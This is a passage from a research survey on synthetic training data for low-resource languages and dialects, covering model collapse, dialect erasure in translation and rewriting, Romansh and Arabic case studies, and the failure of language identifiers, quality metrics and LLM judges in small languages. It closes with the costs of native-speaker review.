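| Frequency of a 1-in-10,000 word, if synthetic text never uses it | 1 in 110,000 | 1 in 10,500 |
| Rise in error under the regression theory | 38% | 5% |

The rare word never disappears from the pool, because the data accumulates and the 50 million human words still contain it about 5,000 times. But in the smaller language its frequency falls by a factor of 11, and a model trained on the pool would seldom write it. In the larger language, its frequency barely changes.

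The last row extends the reasoning of Gerstgrasser and colleagues to batches of unequal size. A batch of b examples that brings the pool to N examples raises the squared error by an amount proportional to b/N². The smaller language does worse, but a rise of 38% is modest for a pool that is 91% synthetic, and further rounds would add little.

But that theory accounts only for random errors. If the generating model always gets the same plural wrong, the mistake recurs throughout the 500 million synthetic words, and the pool contains too little human text to correct it. *Strong Model Collapse* describes such errors better. Which theory fits a language depends on whether its models' errors are random or consistent.

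A developer can change these proportions by repeating the human-written text during training. In the smaller language, repeating it ten times would raise its share of training to 50%. This works only if the developer can tell which text is human-written, and web text in small languages already contains a lot of machine translation.

Sample size matters in practice as well as in theory. When Guo and colleagues cut each generation from 50,000 passages to 5,000, systematicity peaked after one or two generations instead of three. The models reached their final, simplified state by about generation 15, compared with an estimated 25 to 30 for the larger samples.

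Total collapse, in which a single item is all that remains, is not a realistic danger even for a small language. For the simplest sampling model, Schaeffer and colleagues give the expected number of generations as proportional to

D × H

Here D is the number of items in each sample, and H is the entropy of the original distribution, a measure of its variety. With the quadrillion tokens of text that they take as the world's supply, the formula gives trillions of generations or more before total collapse. With 50 million words, D is 20 million times smaller, but the result is still tens of millions of generations. Rare words disappear long before then, as the first table in this section shows.

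No published study appears to have measured what a truly low-resource language loses over many generations of models. The nearest experiments are the translation studies by Bathla and colleagues and by Halder and colleagues, which ran up to three rounds of self-training in languages such as Odia, Malayalam and Manipuri. They measured translation quality but not changes in vocabulary, grammar or dialect.

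In those short tests, the Odia model stopped writing Odia almost entirely, and one Malayalam model's early gains reversed in the third round. These results suggest that a model that is weak in a language may break down within a few rounds, long before the gradual loss of rare words that the theory describes would become noticeable.

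## Whether dialects and rare forms survive generation

In the experiments on repeated training, losses built up from one generation of models to the next. But a rare word or a dialect can also disappear in the first round of synthetic text, even if it was in the model's training data. A developer who trains on that text then starts with a narrower range of the language than people use.

### Why one round of generation favours the standard

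Vanmassenhove, Shterionov and Way (2019), in *Lost in Translation*, describe how translation systems usually prefer likely words, which reduces variety in their output. The English "see" has many French equivalents because French verbs change with the subject, "smart" has masculine and feminine forms in French, and other English words have several French synonyms. A human translator knows that some of these choices depend on grammar and others on taste, but a statistical system has only a list of candidates with different probabilities. Without helpful context, it picks the most frequent one.

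The most frequent forms usually belong to the standard variety, because governments, schools and publishers write in it. *The Generator-Eraser Paradox* (Zaghouani, 2026) describes how this affects Arabic, where Modern Standard Arabic dominates formal writing but people speak regional dialects in daily life. A model writing Tunisian Arabic may therefore form the future tense with the standard *sawfa* instead of the Tunisian *besh*.

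Unsettled spelling can also lead a model to drop a dialect word that is more common than its standard equivalent. Suppose people use the dialect word 60% of the time and the standard word 40% of the time, but spell the dialect word four different ways, each equally often. Each spelling then has a probability of only 15%, so a model that always picks the most likely form will write the standard word every time. At a temperature of 0.3, it would still write the standard word about 87% of the time.

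Software that cleans training text can cause the same loss earlier. Many Arabic speakers replace the letter that marks feminine nouns in the standard language with another that matches their pronunciation. A program built for the standard language would treat this as a spelling mistake, which Zaghouani warns against.

### Early measurements in translation systems

The first measurements predate today's large language models. Vanmassenhove and colleagues trained three types of translation system on about 1.5 million sentence pairs from the European Parliament: an older phrase-based system, a recurrent neural network, and a Transformer, the design most language models now use. Each system then translated the English half of its own training data, so it had already seen a human translation of every sentence.

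The human French text contained about 131,000 distinct words. The Transformer never produced 67% of them, and the phrase-based system never produced 34%. In Spanish, all the systems translated "picture" as *imagen* more often than people did, and the rarest alternatives disappeared.

The neural systems in that test treated each word as a single unit, which makes rare words hard to learn. Vanmassenhove, Shterionov and Gwilliam (2021), in *Machine Translationese*, repeated the work with systems that build words from parts. The Transformer's ratio of distinct French words to total words was 31% below that of the human text, compared with 63% in the earlier test. Much of the original loss therefore seems to have come from the older design, but variety still declined on all nine measures.

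The table shows how often each form of the French word for "president" appeared.

| Text | *président* (masculine) | *présidents* (masculine plural) | *présidente* (feminine) | *présidentes* (feminine plural) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human French | 93,774 | 2,029 | 1,490 | 8 |
| Phrase-based system | 99,367 | 2,019 | 496 | 1 |
| Recurrent network | 95,272 | 2,039 | 291 | 0 |
| Transformer | 92,946 | 1,952 | 617 | 0 |

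*Présidentes* disappeared from the output of both neural systems. Vanmassenhove later used this as an example of what repeated training can do, but the systems had translated the text only once. The word appeared only eight times in the original, so chance could also explain the loss. The fall in *présidente* is stronger evidence, because the Transformer produced it only 41% as often as people had, while its use of the masculine forms barely changed.

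The 2021 paper concludes that languages with more word forms are affected more, but its simplest measure, the ratio of distinct words to total words, doesn't support this. In the recurrent network's output, that ratio fell by about 48% in both French and English, and by 50% in both Spanish and the matching English text.

The earlier paper also tested systems trained on machine-translated English paired with the original human French or Spanish. On new text, their output was about as varied as that of systems trained entirely on human text, which is consistent with the argument for back-translation.

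### Rewriting Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English

A model can also remove regional features from text a person has written. *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (Navneet, Chandra and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of an Indian office worker who writes "Kindly do the needful". An AI assistant changes it to "Please complete the task", which makes the same request without the deference.

The researchers collected 1,490 emails, social media posts and news texts, including 539 in American English for comparison. They listed 108 features of Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English and had five small open models rewrite every text under three prompts. One prompt asked for more professional and grammatical writing, another for clearer writing, and the third for clearer writing that kept regional expressions.

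Across all three prompts, the average erasure rate was 10.26%. It was 11.6% with the professional prompt and 8.2% with the prompt to keep regional expressions, a reduction of 29%. But a direct count of the features gives a much higher figure for the professional prompt:

| Type of feature | Example | Erased |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness and social tone | "Respected sir" | 71.5% |
| Grammar | "discuss about" | 56.3% |
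| Vocabulary | "revert back" for "reply" | 37.1% |
| All | | 53.1% |

The two sets of figures probably differ because many texts had none of the listed features, which appear only 624 times in the whole collection. Navneet and colleagues say they excluded texts without any, but the sample sizes they report include all 1,490 texts. If the texts without listed features were counted as having lost nothing, they would lower the average loss. The direct count is therefore a better guide to how often a feature disappears.

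Some of the erasure also followed from the prompt. A model told to correct grammar will change "discuss about", which isn't standard English. The high erasure rate for politeness is harder to excuse, since "Respected sir" is already professional and grammatical.

With one model, Mistral 7B, the instruction to keep regional expressions also raised the share of cases in which the expression stayed but lost its social meaning, from 8% to 23%. More direct methods reduced erasure further. In a trial with 200 texts, forcing the model to copy the marked expressions cut erasure by 47%. No speakers of these varieties judged the results, so the evidence about social meaning is weak.

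Generated text should not keep every regional feature. *DialectLLM* (2026), which generates conversations in nine varieties of English, warns that people use some features only in speech and would find them odd in a model's writing.

The study measured rewriting and did not train a model on the rewritten text. Its findings still matter for training because people publish text that AI has polished, and developers later collect it. A filter for synthetic text might miss these pages because a person wrote the original.

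### Six varieties of Romansh

Vamvas and colleagues ran the clearest test of what happens to small varieties when a model trains on generated text. When they used Gemini 2.5 Flash to translate German into Romansh, the resulting training data hurt performance on Sutsilvan, the smallest variety. They also had Gemini translate human-written Romansh into German.

The researchers gathered 140 million words of Romansh, mostly from websites, news and schoolbooks. For comparison, they had Gemini translate a similar amount of German into the six Romansh varieties. Both training sets also included 23 million words of human-translated text and dictionary entries. They trained a version of NLLB on each set and tested each version's translations in both directions.

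The table gives BLEU scores for translation from German. The speaker shares are estimates. Rumantsch Grischun is a written standard that planners built mainly from three of the other varieties, and most Romansh web text uses it.

| Variety | Share of speakers | Human translations only | With machine-written Romansh | With human-written Romansh | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rumantsch Grischun | – | 35.9 | 40.8 | 48.1 | 45.3 |
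| Sursilvan | 50% | 29.4 | 31.3 | 44.3 | 37.1 |
| Vallader | 20% | 26.0 | 30.7 | 44.3 | 36.1 |
| Puter | 12% | 31.0 | 23.8 | 44.8 | 34.7 |
| Surmiran | 10% | 25.3 | 18.7 | 42.3 | 27.1 |
| Sutsilvan | 3% | 29.2 | 12.4 | 40.6 | 17.3 |

Training on machine-written Romansh raised scores for the standard and the two largest varieties but lowered them for the three smallest. The gap between the highest and lowest scores widened from 10.6 points to 28.4. Training on human-written Romansh raised every score and narrowed the gap to 7.5 points.

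The scores barely changed when the researchers started from German news and web pages instead of the parliamentary speeches used for the machine-written column, so the speeches' subject matter probably wasn't the cause. Sutsilvan scored 12.1 with the news and web text.

The researchers used a language classifier to check how often Gemini wrote the wrong variety. When they asked for Sutsilvan, the classifier identified only 17% of the text as Sutsilvan. A Sutsilvan dictionary contained fewer than 60% of the words in that text, compared with 88.5% of the words in human-written Sutsilvan. On the test sentences, Gemini's attempts at Sutsilvan matched the Rumantsch Grischun reference translations (22.0 BLEU) better than the Sutsilvan ones (10.6).

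Before training, the researchers relabelled each passage with the variety that the classifier detected, which moved the most obvious mistakes to other labels. The remaining text still did harm. A shortage of text can't explain the result, since the machine-written set had about 5.0 million words labelled as Sutsilvan and the human-written set had 4.4 million.

Translation into German, where the Romansh is only the input, depended less on whether a person or a machine had written the Romansh. On COMET, an automatic quality score from 0 to 100, the average rose from 82.0 with human translations alone to about 90 or 91 with machine-written Romansh and 92.4 with human-written Romansh.

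Vamvas and colleagues then had native speakers blindly compare the systems trained on human-written Romansh with Gemini 3 Pro and human translators. The final results use ratings from 17 people, who rated the main trained system more fluent than Gemini in 63% of direct comparisons and less fluent in 15%. Its lead over Gemini was largest in Sutsilvan and smallest in Rumantsch Grischun. Human translations were still better, winning 53% of comparisons with the trained system and losing 23%.

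The speakers also preferred the trained system for accuracy, though they agreed less with each other on individual texts. They didn't rate any system trained on machine-written Romansh, so the evidence against that method comes from automatic scores.

Having Gemini translate the Romansh into German cost about $315, compared with $350 for translating the parliamentary speeches into Romansh. But few languages with around 50,000 speakers have 140 million words of text available, as Romansh does, including a newspaper archive and a broadcaster's output. For Sutsilvan, training used only about 2.7 million words of human-written text paired with machine-written German, yet the score rose by more than 11 points. Text in the other five varieties may have contributed, because the system learned all six together.

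A stronger generator would probably reduce the confusion but not end it. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash in all six varieties but still scored 28 points lower in Sutsilvan than in Rumantsch Grischun.

### Documenting and erasing Arabic dialects

Models can help people document a dialect, but they can also erase it, which Zaghouani calls the generator-eraser paradox. Someone compiling a Tunisian dictionary could have a model draft entries from sentences that Tunisians wrote, group similar examples or suggest labels for a speaker to confirm. The same model may also replace Tunisian words with standard ones and make the spelling uniform. Each change can be too small to notice, but over a long project they add up to what Zaghouani calls "prestige drift".

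He proposes 12 guidelines. Human text should remain the main material, with synthetic text only as a labelled supplement. Projects should store synthetic text separately and record the model, date and prompt for each item. He suggests capping synthetic text in large collections, for example at 20%. Projects should also keep the original spelling alongside any standardised version. Changing the Gulf Arabic *chinna* to *kinna*, for instance, hides how people pronounce the word.

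Other guidelines call for native speakers to approve everything before release and for regular counts of dialect features, such as *barsha* ("a lot") in North African Arabic. If these features become rarer from one release to the next, someone should find out why.

The paper reports no experiments, so the 20% figure is a suggestion rather than a measured threshold. The Romansh results suggest that a single cap on machine-written text could fail to separate harmful data from helpful data. In both Romansh training sets, more than 90% of the words belonged to sentence pairs with one machine-written side, yet one set harmed the smallest varieties and the other helped them all. A cap that counted only machine-written text in the dialect itself would have distinguished between the two sets.

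Developers already well exceed such a cap in parts of their training data. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes an Arabic-centred language model, reports that Google's Gemma 4 31B generated all 812,160 examples of translation and of conversion between Arabic and Latin script. The examples cover seven dialects, and 91.3% passed automatic checks. For Iraqi Arabic, Gemma even generated the dialect sentences that the Arabic-centred model learned to translate.

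Training on synthetic dialect text can make a model use that dialect more often. Barmandah (*Saudi-Dialect-ALLaM*, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Saudi model on synthetic requests and answers in the Saudi dialects Hijazi and Najdi. The full dataset had only 5,466 examples, and each request included a tag naming the dialect.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers classified as Gulf Arabic | 48.0% | 84.2% |
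| Leakage of Modern Standard Arabic | 32.6% | 6.2% |
| Share of two-word sequences that were unique | 76% | 89% |
| Overlap between answers (self-BLEU, 0 to 1) | 0.017 | 0.66 |

The model moved away from the standard, but the two measures of variety gave opposite results. It repeated fewer short phrases, while its answers became much more alike overall. Shorter answers alone could raise the share of unique phrases, so the increase in overlap is concerning. The only other model in the comparison whose answers overlapped as much was a second version trained on the same data without tags.

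The classifier recognises only five broad types of Arabic and can't distinguish Hijazi from Najdi, so the results don't show whether the model kept the two dialects apart. Native Saudi speakers gave the model 69% for correct dialect, compared with 29% for another Arabic model, but they did not rate the original model.

Language models are known to blend neighbouring dialects. *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026) found that several Arabic models wrote fluently but drifted from a country's dialect toward a wider regional variety. Fine-tuning multilingual models improved their answers but somewhat weakened their control over the dialect.

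Other projects rely on people for the dialect text. *Advancing Dialectal Arabic to Modern Standard Arabic Machine Translation* (2025) kept 43,000 human dialect sentences and had GPT-4o paraphrase only their Modern Standard Arabic translations, because manual tests had shown that existing models wrote dialect poorly. *Nile-Chat* (2025), a set of models for Egyptian Arabic, used 829 million words of audio and video transcripts, since Egyptians mostly speak the dialect rather than write it. About a quarter of its training data is in Latin script, which many Egyptians use online.

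*NileChat* (2025), a different project despite the name, used a teacher model to translate English educational text into Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. The prompts for other generated text included local news, dialect expressions and descriptions of people based on survey data, so that the text would reflect local usage.

Developers can also change how a model selects its output. Alali and Issam (2026), in *Maastricht University at AMIYA*, combined separately trained additions to a model and selected among its candidate outputs using a method that accounts for dialect. This made the model's Syrian, Moroccan and Saudi Arabic more faithful to each dialect without losing meaning. Such selection directly targets the model's tendency to favor frequent forms, but it can't supply dialect words the model never learned.

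### Supplying rare words from a dictionary

A dictionary can supply rare words, and in October 2026 Sinanta and colleagues tested a method designed to get a model to use them. Each prompt included 300 dictionary words, only 30 of which came from the 500 most common. The other 270 were less common words related to a chosen topic, so that the model could combine them sensibly. Most of the languages had no reliable word counts, so the researchers estimated each word's frequency from that of its English equivalent.

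The table compares results for three prompts, averaged over three commercial models. Off-target words are those missing from the language's dictionary. The diversity score, from 0 to 1, measures how many of the words and phrases in a set of paragraphs are distinct and consist entirely of dictionary words.

| Language | Off-target: topic only | Off-target: human examples | Off-target: examples and dictionary | Diversity: human examples | Diversity: examples and dictionary |
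|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 2.8% | 1.8% | 1.4% | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| Vietnamese | 1.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Javanese | 25.2% | 20.0% | 9.0% | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Minangkabau | 37.0% | 22.1% | 6.4% | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| Acehnese | 41.3% | 31.5% | 6.4% | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| Hitu | 83.6% | 60.9% | 6.0% | 0.04 | 0.51 |

Off-target output fell and diversity rose in all six languages, but both measures depend on the dictionary, and this dependence favours the method. The Hitu dictionary has only 1,347 words, so a real Hitu word missing from it could easily count as off-target.

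The Indonesian results are better evidence of a real increase in variety. The Indonesian dictionary has about 71,000 words, and few words were off-target under any prompt, so the higher diversity score must come mainly from less repetition. Native speakers still rated the paragraphs 4.8 out of 5 for fluency, slightly below the 5.0 for paragraphs written with examples alone.

The dictionary prompt's advantage also lasted as the number of Minangkabau sentences increased from 100 to 1,000. The share of distinct phrases fell from about a third to about 15% with the two simpler prompts. It also fell with the dictionary prompt but stayed higher throughout.

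A dictionary can also favour one dialect. The Javanese dictionary mainly covers the Yogyakarta variety, and the annotator the researchers consulted, who speaks the Arekan dialect, found some of its words unfamiliar. Javanese paragraphs averaged 3.8 for fluency with the dictionary and 4.2 with human examples alone. Sinanta and colleagues advise developers to check, before generating text in bulk, that a dictionary covers everyday words and matches the variety its users speak.

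## Whether machine checks can catch bad text in these languages

Most of the methods described so far rely on software to reject bad text. A classifier sorted the Romansh varieties, Gemma scored its own translations into Indian languages, and Alastruey and colleagues filtered back-translated text at several stages. These checkers were also trained on text, and they had the least training text in the languages where generated text is worst.

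### Identifying the language

A language-identification program assigns a passage a probability for each language it covers. The highest probability serves as the program's confidence score, and a filter keeps only passages that score above a chosen cut-off. Alastruey and colleagues used GlotLID, which covers 1,880 languages, and found that its confidence scores also tracked text quality. Passages with low scores tended to contain web-page code or nonsense.

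GlotLID gave lower confidence scores to genuine text in smaller languages, so the team used Bible translations to set a separate cut-off for each language. Suppose the scores average 0.97 for genuine German and 0.70 for genuine Fijian. A single cut-off of 0.90 would keep nearly all the German but discard most of the Fijian, however well written. Lowering it to 0.60 would keep the Fijian but let in more damaged German.

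Bible text may be a misleading guide to other writing. Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) point out in *CommonLID* that for many small languages, these programs have been trained only on religious text, and that GlotLID tends to favour religious pages when it sorts the web. GlotLID probably gives a Bible verse a higher confidence score than a forum post in the same language, so even a separate cut-off could discard everyday writing.

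Loose filtering also causes problems, because English is so much more common than these languages. By Burkert and colleagues' estimates, Common Crawl has about 410,000 times as much English as Fijian. If a program mislabelled one English page in 10,000 as Fijian, the "Fijian" collection would contain about 41 English pages for every page that was actually in Fijian.

To test these programs on ordinary web text, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues had more than 80 volunteers label the language of web pages in 109 languages. They ran eight programs on these pages and on five existing test sets, and concluded that the existing tests overestimate accuracy on web text for many languages. True accuracy may be even lower than they measured, because they used three existing programs to find pages for the volunteers, so text that none of the three programs recognised was unlikely to be included.

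A filter can remove the wrong text. In their own cleaning, they used a simple program to delete stray English lines, but had to exempt Scottish Gaelic, Irish, Nigerian Pidgin, Southern Sotho and Shona because it mistook too many genuine lines in those languages for English.

Closely related languages are the hardest for programs to tell apart. *CHALIS* (2026), a test of difficult cases, gives the example *Je to obrovský problém* ("It is a huge problem"), which is correct in both Czech and Slovak, so no program could assign it to one language. *ConLID* (2025) found that, for the languages it identified least accurately, most errors labelled the text as a language with more data. It mistook Chimborazo Highland Quichua, spoken in Ecuador, for 15 different languages.

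Language identification programs are getting better at telling similar varieties apart, though from a low base. On a standard test of similar varieties, *What Language is This?* (2026) raised the F1 score from 0.53 to 0.72 out of 1. Requiring several programs to agree also reduces errors, but Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues (2026) found in *OpenLID-v3* that this substantially reduced coverage of low-resource languages. Developers who use this method get cleaner text but less of it, and languages with very little text can't easily lose any.

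### Translation scores that ignore the language

In the Odia experiment by Bathla and colleagues, most of the model's supposed Odia translations were in English after self-training. XCOMET-XXL, a neural network that predicts translation quality on a scale from 0 to 100, still scored them between 29.60 and 42.27, up from about 20 before self-training. Anyone looking at XCOMET alone would have concluded that the method worked.

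XCOMET does not check which language a translation is in. Metrics of this kind compare meaning across languages, so an English sentence that repeats the source can score as an accurate translation. Bathla and colleagues treated the XCOMET scores as invalid and relied on chrF++, which fell to nearly zero because English output shares almost no characters or words with a reference in Odia script.

Catching the wrong language by comparing letter sequences with a reference depends on the two languages using different scripts. Czech output would share many letter sequences with a Slovak reference, and a translation in the wrong Romansh variety can still score fairly well. Alastruey and colleagues found that every metric they examined missed cases in which a system was asked for Egyptian Arabic but wrote Modern Standard Arabic.

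Before the Odia test, *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) had already reported that translations in a completely wrong language could score far higher than empty lines or random sentences in the right one. It recommends identifying the language first and giving a score of zero to any translation in the wrong language. This would have caught the Odia failure, but for closely related varieties, the score would depend on a language-identification program that may not be able to tell them apart.

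Metrics can also misjudge text without any sign that the language is wrong. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) compared several systems in Hausa and in Fongbe, a language of Benin. In Fongbe, the small model Qwen2.5-7B came last on every word- and character-matching score, with a chrF++ of 5.30, yet it had the highest COMET score. COMET also separated the systems less clearly in Fongbe, where scores spanned 0.076 points, compared with 0.147 in Hausa. A filter based on COMET could therefore rank the worst Fongbe translations above better ones.

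More human ratings would help expose such failures. Alastruey and colleagues built a quality metric that accepts source text in more than 1,600 languages, but their human ratings cover 161 translation directions. For most of those languages, nobody has checked whether the metric's scores match speakers' judgments.

### Model judges and reward models

Developers also use language models to compare or score answers. *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) tested 25 such models in 23 languages. For each request, the model had to pick the better of two answers, so guessing would score about 50%.

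Averaged over all the models, accuracy ranged from 68.7% in Portuguese to 62.8% in Arabic and was generally higher in languages with more data. The type of model mattered more. General chat models prompted to act as judges scored on average about 3% lower than in English, while models trained specifically on preferences scored more than 8% lower. The table gives results for five of the ten best models.

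| Model | How it judges | Portuguese | Hindi | Persian | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Prompted | 83.9 | 83.2 | 81.9 | 82.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Prompted | 77.8 | 76.8 | 75.5 | 75.0 |
| URM Llama 3.1 8B | Trained reward model | 79.4 | 72.9 | 74.2 | 64.0 |
| BTRM Qwen 2 7B | Trained reward model | 75.5 | 60.9 | 64.4 | 70.3 |
| Tülu 2 13B | Preference-trained chat model | 73.4 | 59.4 | 57.5 | 59.8 |

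*CroCo* (2026) reports that a recent 8-billion-parameter reward model and a recent Qwen judge both beat the models in the original study. But the test doesn't include Hausa, Khmer or Yoruba, so a high average is only weak evidence that these models work well in the languages with the least text.

Picking the better of two answers is also easier than scoring answers consistently across languages. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) had eight models score the same answers in 23 languages. The models gave higher scores in languages with less web text. On a scale from 1 to 5, prompted judges scored answers in the highest-scoring languages, such as Hindi and Hebrew, about half a point above those in Italian or French. For trained reward models, the rank correlation between a language's share of Common Crawl and its average score was −0.81.

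Accuracy on pairs doesn't show whether a judge scores one language too high, because a judge that adds half a point to every Hindi answer still ranks those answers correctly. A filter with a fixed cut-off, however, would accept more of them. One reward model chose the better answer 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian, but with the same cut-off it accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. This 44-percentage-point gap is among the largest in the study.

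The models tended to give higher scores when they were less certain about a text, though uncertainty did not explain the whole effect. Gureja and colleagues produced the translated answers with Google Translate and then had people check and filter them, although Zhou and colleagues describe the answers as professional human translations. Any remaining translation errors should have lowered the scores in the affected languages, which makes the high scores more striking.

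A single cut-off therefore discards too much genuine text in small languages when the filter is language identification, and accepts too much bad text when it is a model judge. Zhou and colleagues found that correcting each language's scores by a fixed amount reduced the differences in acceptance by 60.9% on average. Keeping the best 30% of texts in each language would also avoid comparing scores across languages, but it would still keep bad text if nearly everything in a language was bad.

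Model judges also give inconsistent verdicts across languages. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested five models on five tasks in 25 languages. Agreement between a model's verdicts in different languages averaged about 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and it was particularly poor in low-resource languages. Using larger models or multilingual training did not reliably fix this.

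*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compares machine judges with people most directly. Fluent speakers of seven languages, including Yoruba, Urdu and Hindi, compared 2,205 pairs of answers on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and could call a tie. The best of 12 machine judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched them 68.8% of the time, while always giving the most common verdict would have matched them 66.0% of the time. The gap is wider on a score that gives ties and preferences equal weight, where Gemini gets 49.4 and always giving the most common verdict gets 28.3.

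Gemini scored lowest on naturalness, at 40.2 out of 100, which is the closest of the five criteria to fluency. The judges did worst in Yoruba, where some small models failed to return valid verdicts. The judges date from 2025 or earlier, and current models may do better.

Mikhailov and colleagues found that judges favoured answers from their own model family in nine of the 12 combinations they could test, especially on naturalness and overall quality. This is reason for caution about the Indian-language collection in which Gemma both wrote and scored the translations. Asking a judge for an explanation is no safeguard, since when people disagreed with a verdict, the judge's explanation often still supported it.

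Researchers rarely check for these problems. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* searched a large archive of language-technology research and found 650 papers that mention model judges. Only 33 used them in multilingual or low-resource work, and most of those relied on a single judge.

### Judges that train themselves

A developer without human ratings could have a model generate its own training data. Alfano, Al Marjani and colleagues (2025) did this in *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators* for one narrow skill, judging whether a sentence in a summary is faithful to the original document.

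A model summarised a document correctly, then rewrote the document to contradict the original and summarised the new version. Sentences from the second summary should be false for the original document. The judge assessed each sentence and explained its verdict, and the researchers trained it only on verdicts that matched the expected answer, for up to five rounds. The expected answer depended on which summary the sentence came from, so the judge could not raise its score just by becoming more lenient.

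The method worked best when models were trained on English documents, even for judging other languages. Training on English raised accuracy by an average of 7.8 points across the models tested, compared with 4.4 points for training on Hindi. After training on English, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy in Hindi rose from 69.1% to 81.4%.

Training a judge on the test language tended to make it more accurate only if the starting model already knew that language fairly well, scoring above about 65% on MMMLU, a human-translated test of general knowledge. Below that score, judges trained on the test language tended to be less accurate. Both correlations were weak, at 0.20 and −0.21 respectively. A likely reason for the lower accuracy is that a model that writes a language poorly also writes poor training material in it.

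Faithfulness is largely a question of content, which may be why the ability to judge it carried over so well from English. A judge can learn from English to spot a wrong date in a summary, but not a wrong prefix on a Swahili adjective. Alfano and colleagues found that translating text into English before judging it helped in Hindi, but the translation would hide any faults in the Hindi wording.

### Tests that are machine translations

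Besides filtering synthetic data, developers judge whether it has worked by testing the model trained on it. Many of these tests are machine-translated, including some that Zhu and colleagues used to assess translated pretraining text. A model trained on machine-translated text may have an advantage on such tests over one trained on natural text, because their stilted wording resembles its training data.

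Some translated tests are broken. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) examined tests in Icelandic, including a machine-translated version of HellaSwag, which asks for the best ending to a short description. The annotators judged none of the HellaSwag items they reviewed to be valid. Another test had a half-translated question with the wrong Icelandic word for "protist". Correct translation would not fix some items, such as a science question about why Nevada gets so little rain.

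Other studies find that machine translation does less harm to comparisons between models. *MultiLoKo* (2025) compared human and machine translations of the same questions. Every model scored lower on average with the machine translations, but the models' rankings were almost identical (correlation 0.97). *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) likewise found that human corrections to a machine-translated test for LLM judges made no significant difference.

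Those two studies compared ways of translating a test, but even a perfect translation may measure something different from a test that local people wrote. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) ran 29 models on translated versions of MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, and on tests written in Danish, Estonian, Lithuanian, Norwegian and Swedish. Where the local test covered school subjects, it and the translated test ranked up to about 94% of model pairs in the same order. For questions about Swedish people and events, the figure was about three-quarters.

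Larger models tend to do well on any test, so Thellmann and colleagues also checked whether a model's score on the translated test added information beyond its size and general reading ability in the language. It clearly did in four of seven comparisons, but not for the questions about Sweden. Those questions were the only ones without multiple-choice answers, which may account for some of the difference.

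Native tests also seem to match human judgments better. The *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025) cites a study in which localised tests correlated at 0.68 with human judgments, compared with 0.47 to 0.49 for translated ones. So a translated test can show that synthetic data taught a model more chemistry, but it's poor evidence that the model writes better Odia or knows more about Odisha.

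### Why imperfect filters can still help

An imperfect filter can still help if it rejects bad text more often than good text, and filters in several experiments have done so. Quality scores improved the selection of African-language translations, and a filter for clear content slowed the loss of English vocabulary over ten generations.

Miranda and colleagues offer some support from instruction tuning. Their measures of data quality, which include an AI judge's scores, explained about 66% of the variation in the student models' performance. But the judge's scores were only part of these measures, and all six languages had plenty of text.

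Narrow checks may be more dependable than general ones. *SAGA* (2026) scored a model's sentences in Danish, Icelandic and Norwegian with a parser, a program that works out grammatical structure, and trained the model to prefer the better-scoring ones. Grammar improved in four model families, and both a different parser and native speakers confirmed it. The method needs no human preference labels, but a good parser usually depends on thousands of sentences that linguists have analysed by hand. Most low-resource languages have no such collection, though Danish does.

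### What native-speaker review costs

Mikhailov and colleagues paid their annotators an average of $25 an hour, and each pair of answers took about 12 minutes. Five verdicts with written reasons therefore cost about $5 per pair, or roughly $11,000 for the whole set, not counting a second person's check of the work.

If a reviewer rates one sentence a minute and earns about $25 an hour, reviewing all 15.7 million of GPT-4o's European Parliament translations would cost about $6.5 million, compared with the $5,000 it cost to generate them. Reviewing 200 sentences per language would cost about $80 for each language and would show the share of bad sentences to within about seven percentage points. The same ratings would also show whether an automatic filter was rejecting the right sentences.

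Small human reviews have found faults that software missed. Gureja and colleagues asked native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish to choose the better answer in a sample from their translated test. At first, the speakers agreed with the official answers 80% to 87% of the time. After the researchers removed bad items and settled disputed ones, agreement rose to between 94% and 98%.

Besides the cost, raters can be hard to find. De Gibert and colleagues could not find any for Somali or Scottish Gaelic, although Somali has millions of speakers. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues recruited through regional research groups and online events, and offered co-authorship to anyone who labelled at least 100 documents. They waived that minimum for some of the smallest languages, which had fewer than 100 documents to label.

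## Preference data, safety data and reinforcement learning across languages

Alignment training teaches a model which answers people prefer, which requests to refuse and how to reason through a problem. Human ratings of answers in Hausa or Khmer are scarce, so developers take these judgments from English data or other models.

### Where English enters at each stage

The table follows the stages in order for a developer working on Swahili.

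| Stage | What the developer needs | Usual substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Questions that Swahili speakers ask | Machine-translated English requests |
| Answers | Good and bad answers in Swahili | Translated English answers, or the model's own Swahili |
| Preference labels | Swahili speakers' choices between answers | Labels copied from the English pair, or another model's verdicts |
| Reward model | A scorer that recognises good Swahili | A multilingual model trained on English preferences |
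| Reinforcement learning | A reward for good answers in Swahili | The same scorer, or a program that checks only the final result |

A developer can create and evaluate preference data without involving a single speaker of the language. *CroCo* comes close in its tests on Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh. A Google model translated English requests, and the model being trained generated 64 answers to each. A reward model trained only on English preferences scored the answers, and another model judged the final results.

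### Translating English preference pairs

The simplest way to get preference data is to translate an English request with its better and worse answers, and keep the English label. Developers then often use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the pairs without a separate reward model. For a preferred answer a⁺ and a rejected answer a⁻, the loss is

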